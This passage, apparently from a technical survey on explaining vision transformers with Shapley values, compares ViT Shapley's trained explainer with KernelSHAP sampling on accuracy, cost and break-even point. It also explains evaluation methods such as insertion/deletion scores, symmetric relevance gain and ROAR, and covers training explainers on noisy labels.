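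The sampling baseline is also dated, since newer estimators have been more accurate than KernelSHAP on smaller games. If one of them needed only half as many evaluations as KernelSHAP on 196 patches, it would match the accuracy of one explainer pass with 20,000 evaluations instead of 40,000.

### Exact tests on small games

Cutting the image into a few large blocks gives reference values with no sampling error, because a program can evaluate every coalition. The KernelSHAP runs above processed about 167 evaluations per second. At that speed, exact values take this long for one image:

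| Blocks | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 3 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 6.5 minutes |
| 4 × 5 | about 1 million | 1.7 hours |
| 5 × 5 | about 34 million | 56 hours |

Exact values for 20 blocks therefore take about as long as the slowest reference run for 196 patches. Exact tests with more blocks would need a method that avoids enumerating every coalition. Boetius and colleagues computed tight bounds on Shapley values for games with up to 2⁶⁰ coalitions, but their networks classified tabular data.

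Exact Shapley values can reveal differences between estimators that a sampled reference would obscure. In the PolySHAP experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 30 images, each divided into nine blocks. The table gives the squared error per block as a mean and a median over the images, with paired sampling where it applies.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00076 | 0.00057 |
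| KernelSHAP | 0.000033 | 0.000011 |
| Third-order PolySHAP | 0.000027 | 0.000018 |

PolySHAP had a lower mean error than KernelSHAP but a higher median error. KernelSHAP was more accurate on a typical image but made larger errors on a few hard ones, so the choice between them depends on whether typical errors or occasional large ones matter more. The typical errors here are well under 0.01 per block, and approximate reference values could easily be off by that much.

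Fumagalli and colleagues tested their odd estimator in the same way, on 30 predictions with 16 blocks each. Both papers compared sampling methods only with each other, not with a trained explainer.

This test requires an explainer trained to output a value for each block. A 196-patch explainer can't be tested directly, because summing its estimates within a block doesn't give the block's Shapley value. The exact game therefore tests the training method and the code, but doesn't measure the accuracy of the explainer used in practice.

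Success on 16 blocks may not carry over to 196 patches. The PolySHAP experiments used up to 20,000 evaluations per image, which is 31% of the 65,536 coalitions of 16 blocks. The estimators never drew the same coalition twice, so their error would shrink to zero as the budget approached that total. With 196 patches, no feasible budget covers a noticeable fraction of the coalitions.

The Shapley values are also larger, averaging up to 0.0625 for 16 blocks compared with 0.005 for 196 patches. An error of 0.005 is therefore minor for blocks but as large as the values for patches. A trained explainer's task is also easier with blocks, because it has to learn only 16 numbers per class and doesn't have to locate objects precisely.

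Finally, these small games replace hidden blocks with a fixed baseline value instead of using attention masking and a surrogate. Their value functions may be harder or easier to estimate than the one that ViT Shapley learns.

### Running time

An explainer is very fast once trained. The table compares it with KernelSHAP and two simpler methods. RISE hides random sets of patches and scores each patch by the average prediction when that patch is visible.

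| Method | Model evaluations | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley explainer | one explainer pass | 0.010 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 197 | 0.81 seconds |
| RISE | 2,000 | 8.2 seconds |
| Paired KernelSHAP, as accurate as the explainer | 40,000 | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary KernelSHAP, as accurate as the explainer | 120,000 | 12 minutes |
| Paired KernelSHAP, converged | 300,000 to 1.2 million | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

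Covert and colleagues timed the first three methods on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. The 4- and 12-minute figures follow from the speed of the converged runs. Newer cards would shorten the times in every row. The first row leaves out the efficiency correction.

By these figures, the explainer is about 24,000 times faster than a KernelSHAP run of equal accuracy. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because the explainer processed images in batches of 16, while RISE and leave-one-out ran one input at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics card. During the explainer's training, the surrogate handled about 440 coalitions per second, using larger batches and lower numerical precision. At that speed, 40,000 evaluations would take 90 seconds, making the explainer about 9,000 times faster.

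A better sampling method saves time only by needing fewer model evaluations. Fumagalli and colleagues found that, on a vision transformer game, estimators differed negligibly in the rest of their computation.

Speedups also depend on how long the sampling baseline runs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, from November 2026, reports that Seq2SHAP, its trained explainer for models that answer questions about images, is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP "with little loss in accuracy". Each explanation takes two passes of the explained model and one pass of a much smaller explainer, which uses the explained model's internal state instead of processing the image again. A longer KernelSHAP run would have produced a larger ratio, so the gap between 187 and 24,000 doesn't make Seq2SHAP a worse explainer.

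### How many images repay the training

The comparison with KernelSHAP allows a rough estimate of when training pays off. On ImageNette, training used 32 coalitions for each of 9,469 images in each of 100 epochs. Dividing the total by the 40,000 evaluations of an equally accurate KernelSHAP run gives the number of images at which the two methods take equal computation:

$$N=\frac{9{,}469\times100\times32}{40{,}000}=\frac{30.3\text{ million}}{40{,}000}\approx760$$

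After about 760 images, the explainer has used less computation than paired KernelSHAP would need for the same accuracy. Measured in hours, the break-even point can come sooner. Training took 19 hours, and KernelSHAP would explain about 285 images in that time at four minutes each. The two break-even points differ because the surrogate ran faster during training than in the KernelSHAP runs. Training also used two graphics cards, so KernelSHAP could explain more images in the same 19 hours if it ran on both.

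The count of 30.3 million covers only the surrogate's passes on sampled coalitions. The other costs vary a lot in size:

- **Updating the explainer.** Training runs the explainer about 950,000 times and computes a gradient each time. A gradient takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this adds the equivalent of about 2.8 million passes.
- **The efficiency correction.** The surrogate also has to process each complete training image, which adds about 950,000 passes.
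- **Fine-tuning the surrogate.** This took 50 epochs, or about 470,000 training examples. Sampling needs the same surrogate, so the cost usually cancels out.
- **Trying out designs.** Covert and colleagues compared six explainer architectures. If each took a full training run, the total was about 182 million evaluations, which moves the break-even point to about 4,500 images.
- **Checking the result.** Reference values for 100 images took between 30 million and 120 million evaluations, at least about as many as training itself.

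The first three items barely change the break-even point, but the last two can raise it from hundreds of images to several thousand, at least for the first explainer a team builds. A team that reuses a proven design and checks only a few images breaks even closer to 760 images.

The break-even point also depends on how accurate the explanations need to be. If users can accept twice the explainer's typical error, sampling needs a quarter as many evaluations, or 10,000 per image, and the break-even point is about 3,000 images. If they need half the explainer's typical error, sampling needs 160,000 evaluations per image, and there is no break-even point because this explainer can't reach that accuracy.

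Larger training sets also require more computation. ImageNet's full training set has about 1.28 million images, so the same training procedure would take 4.1 billion surrogate passes, as many as KernelSHAP would use on about 100,000 images. A large dataset probably doesn't need 100 epochs, since each epoch includes many similar images, but the number of passes would have to fall a lot to bring the break-even point back below a thousand images.

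The calculation also assumes that the classifier does not change. An explainer trained for one version may be inaccurate for the next, and retraining it reduces total computation only if the explainer saves more before the following update than the retraining used.

### Errors on single images and new data

An average over 100 images is weak evidence about any one of them. Sampling has an important advantage for individual images because it estimates the error of each explanation and can continue until that error is small enough. An explainer outputs 196 numbers per class with no indication of how reliable they are.

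Checking the sum of the estimated Shapley values doesn't reveal errors in the individual values, because the efficiency correction makes the sum right for every image. The sum before correction isn't a useful check either. When training applies the correction at every step, the loss doesn't depend on the uncorrected sum, so the explainer isn't trained to make it accurate.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example from text classification in which a model labeled a restaurant review as negative. A careful estimate of the Shapley values gave the words "not amazing" much of the credit. A trained explainer missed these words and wrongly credited the phrase "Better than", and its output contained nothing to distinguish this explanation from the accurate ones.

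The risk is greater for images unlike those in the training set. Suppose nearly all the parachutes in the training images are in the sky, and a user wants to explain the prediction for a parachute lying in a field. The explainer may give too much credit to the top of the image, where parachutes usually are. Covert and colleagues compared the explainer with KernelSHAP only on ImageNette, the dataset it was trained on, so their results don't show how much accuracy it would lose on such images.

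With enough evaluations, sampling would estimate the surrogate's Shapley values correctly even for the parachute in the field. But the surrogate was trained on the same photographs as the explainer, so its predictions for partly hidden images may also be poor when the scene is unfamiliar. Sampling therefore removes the explainer's error but not the surrogate's. Comparing the surrogate with the original classifier on complete images gives some warning of the surrogate's error.

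A team that wants to use an explainer on a new kind of image can repeat the 2022 comparison on a small scale. Computing reference values for 20 new images takes 6 million evaluations (300,000 per image), or about ten hours at the speed of the earlier runs. This is a fifth of the computing needed for training. A test on 20 images can detect a general loss of accuracy but is too small to find rare failures.

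### Selective explanations

*Selective Explanations* proposes using the explainer for most inputs and adding sampling only where the explainer is likely to be wrong. The method must first predict the explainer's error without the true Shapley values, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

The first, deep uncertainty, trains several explainers that differ only in their random starting point. For each input, it calculates the variance of their estimates for each feature and averages these variances. A high average suggests that the explanation is unreliable. The experiments used 20 explainers, which take 20 times as much computation to train as one. The method can't detect an error that all the explainers share, such as a bias learned from the same unrepresentative training images.

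The second method, learned uncertainty, trains one additional network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate. This takes much less computation than training 20 explainers. The sampled estimate also has errors, so the network partly learns which inputs have Shapley values that are hard to estimate by sampling. If the sampling error is similar for all inputs, it raises every prediction by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

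The user then decides what share of inputs should keep the explainer's output, such as 80%. The program calculates the uncertainty for a separate set of inputs and sets the threshold so that 80% of them fall below it. Any new input with uncertainty above the threshold gets additional sampling.

For these inputs, the method doesn't discard the explainer's output. It uses the output as an "initial guess" and combines it with a sampled estimate:

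$$\hat\phi=\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{explainer}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampling}}$$

The sampling runs independently of the guess, although the name suggests it starts there. The program then averages the two results, using a weight λ that depends on the uncertainty. For each group of inputs with similar uncertainty, it finds the λ that brings the combined estimates closest to a second sampled estimate. It needs this second estimate because comparing with the first would always give λ = 0, which matches the first estimate perfectly just by ignoring the guess.

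A short calculation shows why the average can be better than either part. Let E be the explainer's expected squared error and V that of sampling. If the sampling errors are independent of the explainer's and average out to zero, the combined error is

$$\lambda^2E+(1-\lambda)^2V$$

This is smallest at λ = V/(E + V), where it equals EV/(E + V). That is less than both E and V.

Because V is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, combining an explainer as accurate as n₀ evaluations with n new evaluations gives the accuracy of n₀ + n. For a typical ImageNette image, n₀ is about 40,000, so 2,000 new evaluations would reduce the squared error by only 5%. On an image where the explainer is no more accurate than 2,000 evaluations, 2,000 new evaluations would halve the squared error. The method therefore depends on finding the images where the explainer is likely to be inaccurate.

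Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on two tabular and two text datasets, with 4,000 examples from each. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error on all inputs and on the half with the lowest predicted uncertainty, before any additional sampling.

| Dataset | All inputs | Least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
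| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

The uncertainty measures worked well on the census and toxic-text data, where the error fell by more than three quarters, but less well on the news data. On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty found poor explanations almost as well as a ranking based on the actual errors.

Taking a weighted average of the two estimates also worked better than replacing the explainer's estimate with the sampled one. On two datasets, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the explainer's, so replacement made the explanations worse, while the weighted average improved them. The worst explanations improved the most. After additional sampling for 20% of the Yelp reviews, the worst 4% of explanations had a higher Spearman correlation than the worst 10% had before.

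Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test image classifiers, and their sampling budgets would be small for a vision transformer. For the text models, they used 12 random orders of the words. With 196 patches, 12 orders take about 2,350 evaluations, which would help only where the explainer is very inaccurate. If a user explains 10,000 images and uses a larger budget of 40,000 evaluations for each of the most doubtful 10%, the additional sampling takes 40 million evaluations, more than it took to train the explainer.

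### Choosing between the methods

For a few dozen images, sampling is the better choice. Paired KernelSHAP takes four minutes per image, so it explains 50 images in under four hours. Training an explainer takes 19 hours on two cards, and its accuracy is still uncertain afterward. Sampling also suits classifiers that change often. If a new version arrives every week and users request 200 explanations a week, training a new explainer each time takes longer than computing all 200 by sampling.

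The number of images matters less when someone will act on a single explanation, as when a doctor checks why a classifier called an X-ray abnormal. Only sampling provides an error estimate for that image and a way to reduce the error if necessary. Covert and colleagues list a need for high-quality explanations among the reasons to train an explainer. That makes sense if the alternative is a quick method based on attention or gradients, but in their own results a long KernelSHAP run is more accurate than the trained explainer.

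An explainer is better when explanations must appear immediately, for example in a program that shows a heatmap next to every prediction. Even 90 seconds per image would be too long there, however few images there are. An explainer is also better for large collections of similar images that users want to inspect one by one. After training, it can explain 10,000 images in less than two minutes, while KernelSHAP would need about four weeks at four minutes per image.

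Sampling can still be the better choice for a large collection if a researcher wants only an average over the images, such as the average credit a classifier gives to the patches along the border. Random sampling errors mostly cancel in such an average. If each sampled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.0006. But an explainer that overestimates the border patches by 0.002 on every image would also overestimate the average by 0.002. At 2,000 evaluations per image, sampling would take 2 million evaluations for all 1,000 images, about a fifteenth of the computation needed to train the explainer.

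The two methods also work well together when there are many images but only a few will inform decisions. A user can run the explainer on the whole collection to find unusual explanations, such as high credit for the background, and then run KernelSHAP to convergence on those few images.

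## Scoring attributions by inserting and deleting patches

Running KernelSHAP on 1,000 test images would take three to twelve weeks at the speed of the reference runs, so researchers usually score explanations without knowing the true Shapley values. They add or remove patches in order of estimated importance and record how quickly the model's prediction changes.

These scores also allow comparisons with methods that don't estimate Shapley values, such as attention weights, because both kinds of method can rank the patches. The distance between an attention weight and a Shapley value means little, since an attention weight isn't a change in probability.

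Object outlines drawn by people are a poor substitute for the true values. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that if a classifier recognizes a car by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is correct but would score poorly against the car's outline. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, tested explanations of pet photographs against the animals' outlines and by adding and removing patches. Simple gradient maps put 76% of their top-ranked area inside the outline, compared with 48% for RISE, but adding and removing patches in RISE's order changed the predictions faster than using the gradient maps' order.

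### The two procedures

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores. To compute the insertion score, one adds patches to an empty image from most to least important and evaluates the model after each one. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of patches added. The deletion score is the corresponding area when patches are removed from the full image in the same order. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

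In the three-patch game, ranking by Shapley value gives the order A, B, C (head, body, lawn):

| Patches added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.617 |
| Deletion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, so its area is a third of the average of the two probabilities at its ends. For insertion this gives

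$$\tfrac13(0.35+0.7+0.8)=0.617$$

A random order scores 0.494 on average for both insertion and deletion. The two averages are always equal, because deleting patches in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order.

With 196 patches, the insertion and deletion scores together take 392 evaluations per image. Scoring 1,000 images takes 392,000, about as many as one of the shorter KernelSHAP reference runs.

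The original procedure, by Petsiuk and colleagues, deleted pixels by replacing them with a constant value. For insertion, it started from a blurred image, because sharp-edged regions on a blank background can look like objects (an oval might look like a balloon). Covert and colleagues instead hide patches with attention masking and evaluate the surrogate. This avoids false edges, but the scores then measure the patches' effects on the surrogate, not on the deployed classifier.

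### Symmetric relevance gain

Either score alone can miss a bad ranking. Suppose the probability is 0.8 whenever the head or the body is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The order head, lawn, body wrongly ranks the lawn above the body, but its insertion score is 0.683, the same as for head, body, lawn, because the probability stays at 0.8 once the head is inserted. The deletion scores do differ, at 0.683 for the wrong order and 0.45 for the right one, because the probability falls only when both the head and the body are gone.

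The reverse happens if the classifier needs both the head and the body. Removing the head alone then lowers the probability to 0.1, so both orders have the same deletion score and only their insertion scores differ.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. It is 0.617 − 0.35 = 0.267 in the original three-patch game, and it averages zero for a random order with any model.

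One study ranked several explanation methods under 40 removal setups. Deletion scores produced 17 different rankings, insertion scores produced 23, and the difference between the two scores produced only 7. However, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings by the difference can still depend on how pixels are replaced.

The difference compares each coalition S with its complement, as paired sampling does. If patches interact only in pairs, the same algebra gives

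$$v(S)-v(D\setminus S)=2\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl[v(D)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

At every step, the right side is largest when S contains the patches with the highest Shapley values. In such games, ordering patches by their exact Shapley values therefore gives the highest possible symmetric relevance gain. Vision transformers also have more complicated interactions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

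### ViT Shapley's scores

In 2022 Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with ten other methods on 1,000 test images each from ImageNette and MURA. For MURA, they used X-rays that the classifier had labeled abnormal. The table includes four of the other methods and a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network's layers using fixed rules. The gradient method measures how much a small change to each patch affects the prediction.

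| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley had the best score in every column, and its largest leads were in deletion. On MURA deletion, it scored 0.307, while the next best method, the gradient method, scored 0.537. RISE came second on insertion for both datasets, but on ImageNette deletion it was behind both LRP and the gradient method.

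The test somewhat favors ViT Shapley, because Covert and colleagues scored all the methods with the surrogate that ViT Shapley's explainer had learned to explain, whereas RISE and leave-one-out calculated their values by setting pixels to zero. In a test by Blücher and colleagues on a convolutional network, Shapley values had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47 when they were calculated and scored with the same removal method. The gain fell to 0.40 when the two methods differed, but it was still higher than for any other type of explanation the team tried.

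Naouar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a newer pretrained vision transformer. ViT Shapley again scored far better than RISE on ImageNette deletion (0.584 against 0.754; lower is better). But on the pet photographs, RISE was slightly better on both scores, and its symmetric relevance gain was 0.637 against 0.611 for ViT Shapley. ViT Shapley's lead over simpler methods therefore depends on the dataset and the classifier.

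### Why insertion hardly separates the methods on ImageNette

ImageNette's objects are large, so the surrogate can usually recognize them from a few random patches. Suppose the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.99 at a single point as patches appeared. To match the reported scores, the jump would have to come after about 9 of the 196 patches for the random order (0.951) and after about one for ViT Shapley (0.985). The ranking of the other 187 or so patches would hardly affect the insertion score.

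No insertion score can exceed 1, so a method can improve on a random order by at most 0.049. ViT Shapley improved on it by 0.034 and RISE by 0.026. Deletion scores, where lower is better, can improve much more, because the random order's score of 0.951 could in principle fall to zero. ViT Shapley lowered the score by 0.260 and RISE by 0.091. To get a low deletion score, a method has to find nearly all the patches that show the object, since the surrogate can recognize it from a few that remain.

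Deletion scores also depend on the classifier. Covert and colleagues repeated the ImageNette test with vision transformers of four sizes:

| Classifier size | Random order | ViT Shapley | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.907 | 0.457 | 0.602 |
| Small | 0.934 | 0.591 | 0.695 |
| Base | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| Large | 0.956 | 0.742 | 0.857 |

ViT Shapley had the lowest deletion score at every size, but its score rose from 0.457 to 0.742 as the classifier grew. The random order's score also rose, which suggests that larger networks need fewer patches to recognize an object, so the increase doesn't mean that ViT Shapley's explanations got worse. A deletion score of 0.65 would be the best in the table for the Large classifier but worse than RISE's 0.602 for the Tiny one, so deletion scores from papers that use different classifiers can't be compared directly.

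### Explaining the other classes

An explainer also estimates Shapley values for classes to which the model assigns a low probability. In a photograph of a parachute, for example, a few patches might look like part of a church. Covert and colleagues tested these estimates on ImageNette by averaging the scores over the nine incorrect classes.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.093 | 0.001 |
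| RISE | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| LRP | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Random order | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Insertion is the more useful score here because the probabilities of these classes are already close to zero. Removing patches can lower them by only about 0.005, but adding the right patches can raise them a lot. ViT Shapley's insertion score was four times as high as RISE's.

LRP did worse than a random order on both the insertion and deletion scores. Covert and colleagues found that many methods give similar maps for every class. In an image of a parachute, a map that highlights the parachute for every class ranks the strongest evidence against "church" first. Inserting patches in that order keeps the probability of "church" low, and deleting them in that order raises it.

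### ViT Shapley and converged KernelSHAP

A deletion score of 0.691 is hard to judge without knowing what accurate Shapley values would score, so Covert and colleagues also scored converged KernelSHAP estimates on 100 ImageNette images. KernelSHAP and the explainer estimate the Shapley values of the same surrogate, so this comparison shows how much the explainer's errors affect its scores. The last column below gives the explainer's improvement over a random order as a share of KernelSHAP's improvement.

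| Score | Random order | ViT Shapley | Converged KernelSHAP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, true class | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 87% |
| Deletion, true class | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.589 | 72% |
| Insertion, other classes | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 58% |

For deletion, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.951-0.691}{0.951-0.589}=\frac{0.260}{0.362}\approx72\%$$

By the same measure, LRP achieved 48% and RISE 25%. The explainer therefore gets most of the benefit of accurate Shapley values for the true class, but a better one could still score noticeably higher. There is more room for improvement on the other classes, where the explainer's correlation with the reference values was also lower.

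These shares are approximate because the KernelSHAP scores come from 100 images and the others from 1,000. KernelSHAP's deletion score has a 95% margin of error of 0.053, so the 72% for deletion could be from about 63% to 84%. The 87% for insertion is less informative because it is the ratio of two very small gains.

### Scores that use the sizes of the values

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how the attributions rank the patches. In the three-patch game, the earlier estimates of 0.317, 0.267 and 0.117 would therefore get the same scores as the exact values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

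To take the sizes of the scores into account, Naouar and colleagues order the patches at random, with higher-scoring patches more likely to come early. A patch with a much higher score than the rest nearly always comes first, while patches with similar scores often change places. The method first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so it would still treat the two sets of estimates above as identical.

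Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the attributions more directly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines an explanation as satisfying sensitivity-n if removing any n features changes the output by exactly the sum of their attributions. When n is the total number of features, this is the efficiency property. Leave-one-out satisfies the condition for n = 1 by construction.

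The paper proves that the methods it studied satisfy the condition for every n only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per feature can't represent interactions. Exact Shapley values don't satisfy it either. In the three-patch game, removing the head from the full image lowers the probability by 0.3, but its Shapley value is 0.4. In practice, researchers therefore measure a correlation over random sets S of n patches:

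$$\text{Corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i,\;v(D)-v(D\setminus S)\Bigr)$$

For the exact values in the three-patch game, it is 0.996 for n = 1 and 0.999 for n = 2.

Covert and colleagues measured this for set sizes from 14 to 182 patches, with 1,000 random sets per image and size. ViT Shapley did best overall, but leave-one-out did best for the largest sets. They call the leave-one-out result natural. This makes sense if set size means the number of visible patches, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one patch from a nearly complete image.

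Faithfulness correlation was originally almost the same measure. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) fixes the number of removed features, as does *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Covert and colleagues instead calculate one correlation over sets of all sizes, with each size equally likely. This takes into account whether the attributions add up correctly across sizes, but it also rewards methods just for reflecting that removing more patches usually lowers the probability more. In the three-patch game, the exact Shapley values score 0.99, but giving every patch an equal share still scores 0.90, even though equal shares don't show which patches matter.

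The same effect probably explains why the faithfulness scores on ImageNette are so close together. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a deletion score of 0.942, hardly better than a random order. But its faithfulness score was 0.703, within the margin of error of ViT Shapley's 0.711. Covert and colleagues used the absolute values of SmoothGrad's gradients, so the sum of its attributions always grows as the set of patches gets larger.

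For the other classes, removing patches tends to raise the probability. SmoothGrad's faithfulness for these classes was −0.683, while ViT Shapley, which can give patches negative values, scored 0.672.

### Retraining with patches removed

All the scores so far evaluate a fixed model on incomplete images. These images may be unlike those in its training set, which Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe as a major concern with this kind of test. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids the problem by training a new classifier on images with patches already missing:

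1. Explain every image in the training, validation and test sets.
2. Remove the highest-ranked patches from each image.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the missing patches contained information that the new classifier couldn't find elsewhere in the image. The drop can't be due simply to the classifier being unfamiliar with missing patches. But ROAR needs a new training run for every explanation method and every number of removed patches. It also tests whether the patches help a new classifier, not whether the original one used them.

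Covert and colleagues ran four versions of this test on ImageNette. The first used the surrogate without further training, since it can already handle missing patches. The second used a separate classifier trained from the start with random masking. In both, accuracy fell fastest with ViT Shapley's ranking.

In the third version, which retrained a classifier as ROAR prescribes, several other methods caused a faster drop than ViT Shapley. Covert and colleagues think this is because the new classifier can infer the class from the gaps. If an explanation accurately marks a parachute, removing those patches leaves a parachute-shaped hole that the classifier can learn to recognize. The researchers also used each image's true class to choose which patches to remove, so the pattern of gaps could depend on the correct answer.

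To test this explanation, they retrained the classifier without position embeddings, so that it couldn't tell where the gaps were. ViT Shapley then caused the fastest drop when only a few patches were missing. This supports their explanation, but not conclusively, because the change also prevents the classifier from using the arrangement of the remaining patches.

ViT Shapley did best in all four versions of the reverse test, which kept only the most important patches and measured how quickly accuracy rose. These included the version in which it had lost when patches were removed.

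## Other ways to train the estimator

ViT Shapley uses the FastSHAP loss to train a full-size network, separate from the classifier, to match individual coalition values. Later methods train on rough Shapley estimates instead of individual coalition values, replace the squared error, train far fewer parameters, or build the explanation into the classifier.

### Training on noisy labels

Accurate Shapley labels for a whole training set take too much computation, but *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that rough labels are enough if they are right on average. The method runs a sampling estimator briefly on each training image, stores the result as the label, and trains the explainer with an ordinary squared-error loss to predict these labels.

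The roughest labels in their image experiments came from KernelSHAP with 512 evaluations, or 2.6 per patch. Such an estimate would be a poor explanation by itself. To see why a network can still learn from it, write $\tilde\phi$ for an image's noisy label, $\bar\phi$ for the average label over many sampling runs, and $\hat\phi$ for the explainer's output. The expected loss for that image is

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\|\hat\phi-\bar\phi\|^2+\mathbb E\|\tilde\phi-\bar\phi\|^2$$

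The cross term is zero because the noise $\tilde\phi-\bar\phi$ averages to zero whatever the explainer outputs. The last term is the variance of the labels, which training can't change, so the best output is $\bar\phi$. If the estimator is unbiased, $\bar\phi$ is the exact Shapley value.

In the three-patch game, permutation sampling with a single random order gives the head, body and lawn either 0.5, 0.2 and 0 or 0.3, 0.4 and 0, with equal probability. Neither label is correct, but the exact values have the lower average loss:

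| Explainer's output | Loss if the label is 0.5, 0.2, 0 | Loss if the label is 0.3, 0.4, 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0 (exact) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Now suppose a faulty sampler always uncovers the head before the body. Every label is then 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These labels contain no noise, and the explainer can learn them perfectly, but its value for the head will always be 0.1 too high.

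Covert and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let B be the labels' average squared bias and e the amount by which the explainer's loss exceeds the label variance. The explainer's mean squared error then satisfies

$$\bigl(\sqrt e-\sqrt B\bigr)^2\le\text{mean squared error}\le\bigl(\sqrt e+\sqrt B\bigr)^2$$

As training brings e down to zero, the error approaches B, and no amount of further training removes it.

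Noise affects only the speed of learning. For a linear model trained by gradient descent, they prove that the expected value of e after T steps is at most

$$\frac{C\,(N+c)}{T+1}$$

where N is a weighted average of the label variance, and C and c don't depend on the noise. When N is much larger than c, labels with twice the variance need about twice as many steps for the same guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and they can memorize the noise in the labels when each image keeps the same label in every epoch. To guard against this, the researchers kept the version of the explainer with the lowest loss on validation images, which also had noisy labels.

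### How well noisy labels worked

The experiments used ImageNette, a Base-size vision transformer and ViT Shapley's explainer architecture. Covert and colleagues computed reference values by running KernelSHAP with a million evaluations on each of 100 images. An explainer trained on labels that each used 512 evaluations had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 evaluations, roughly 40 times as many. The reference values have about a fiftieth of the squared error of a 20,000-evaluation estimate, so their noise had little effect on this result.

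The total computation was equivalent to about 7.6 million evaluations, a quarter of what ViT Shapley's training used for sampled coalitions alone. Labeling the 9,469 training images took 4.8 million evaluations, and labeling the 1,962 validation images took another million. Fifty epochs of training used as much computation as 1.7 million evaluations. At 20,000 evaluations per image, KernelSHAP would use the same total on about 380 images.

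These savings come mostly from stopping at a smaller budget. When compared at equal total computation, explainers trained on noisy labels and explainers trained with the FastSHAP loss had similar errors, and FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest budget. The main advantages of noisy labels are that the loss is simpler and that any unbiased sampling method can produce them.

Researchers who already have noisy Shapley value estimates for a few hundred images can also improve those estimates by training an explainer on them, with little extra computation. Another test compared this approach with KernelSHAP on the same computing budget. KernelSHAP used 2,440 evaluations per image, while the other approach used 2,257 per image to produce the noisy labels and the rest of the budget to train the explainer. The explainer's estimates for those same images were more accurate at every dataset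 size tested, from 250 images to about 10,000. The explainers were also more accurate than KernelSHAP on new images for most dataset sizes.

The clearest evidence about bias came from SGD-Shapley, which solves KernelSHAP's regression approximately, in small gradient steps. Its estimates are biased, but they often had the lowest squared error of the three sampling methods tested. Explainers trained on these estimates were less accurate than the estimates themselves on all four measures. Explainers that used KernelSHAP, which has little bias, or permutation sampling, which has none, for their training labels were more accurate than those labels. The accuracy of individual labels is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are for training.

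A squared-error loss also works best when the values are of similar size from image to image. Covert and colleagues had more trouble with Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every coalition the same weight, because a few images had much larger values than the rest and dominated the loss. Rescaling each label to the same length improved the rankings but introduced bias, because the length has to be computed from the noisy label. Shapley values needed no rescaling because the efficiency property keeps them on a more consistent scale.

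### Moving the skill to other datasets

An explainer normally has to be retrained for each new classifier. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* tries to avoid this by adding and subtracting network weights. The method uses CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with text descriptions of the classes. Because the class names are given as text, classifiers for different datasets have the same set of trainable weights.

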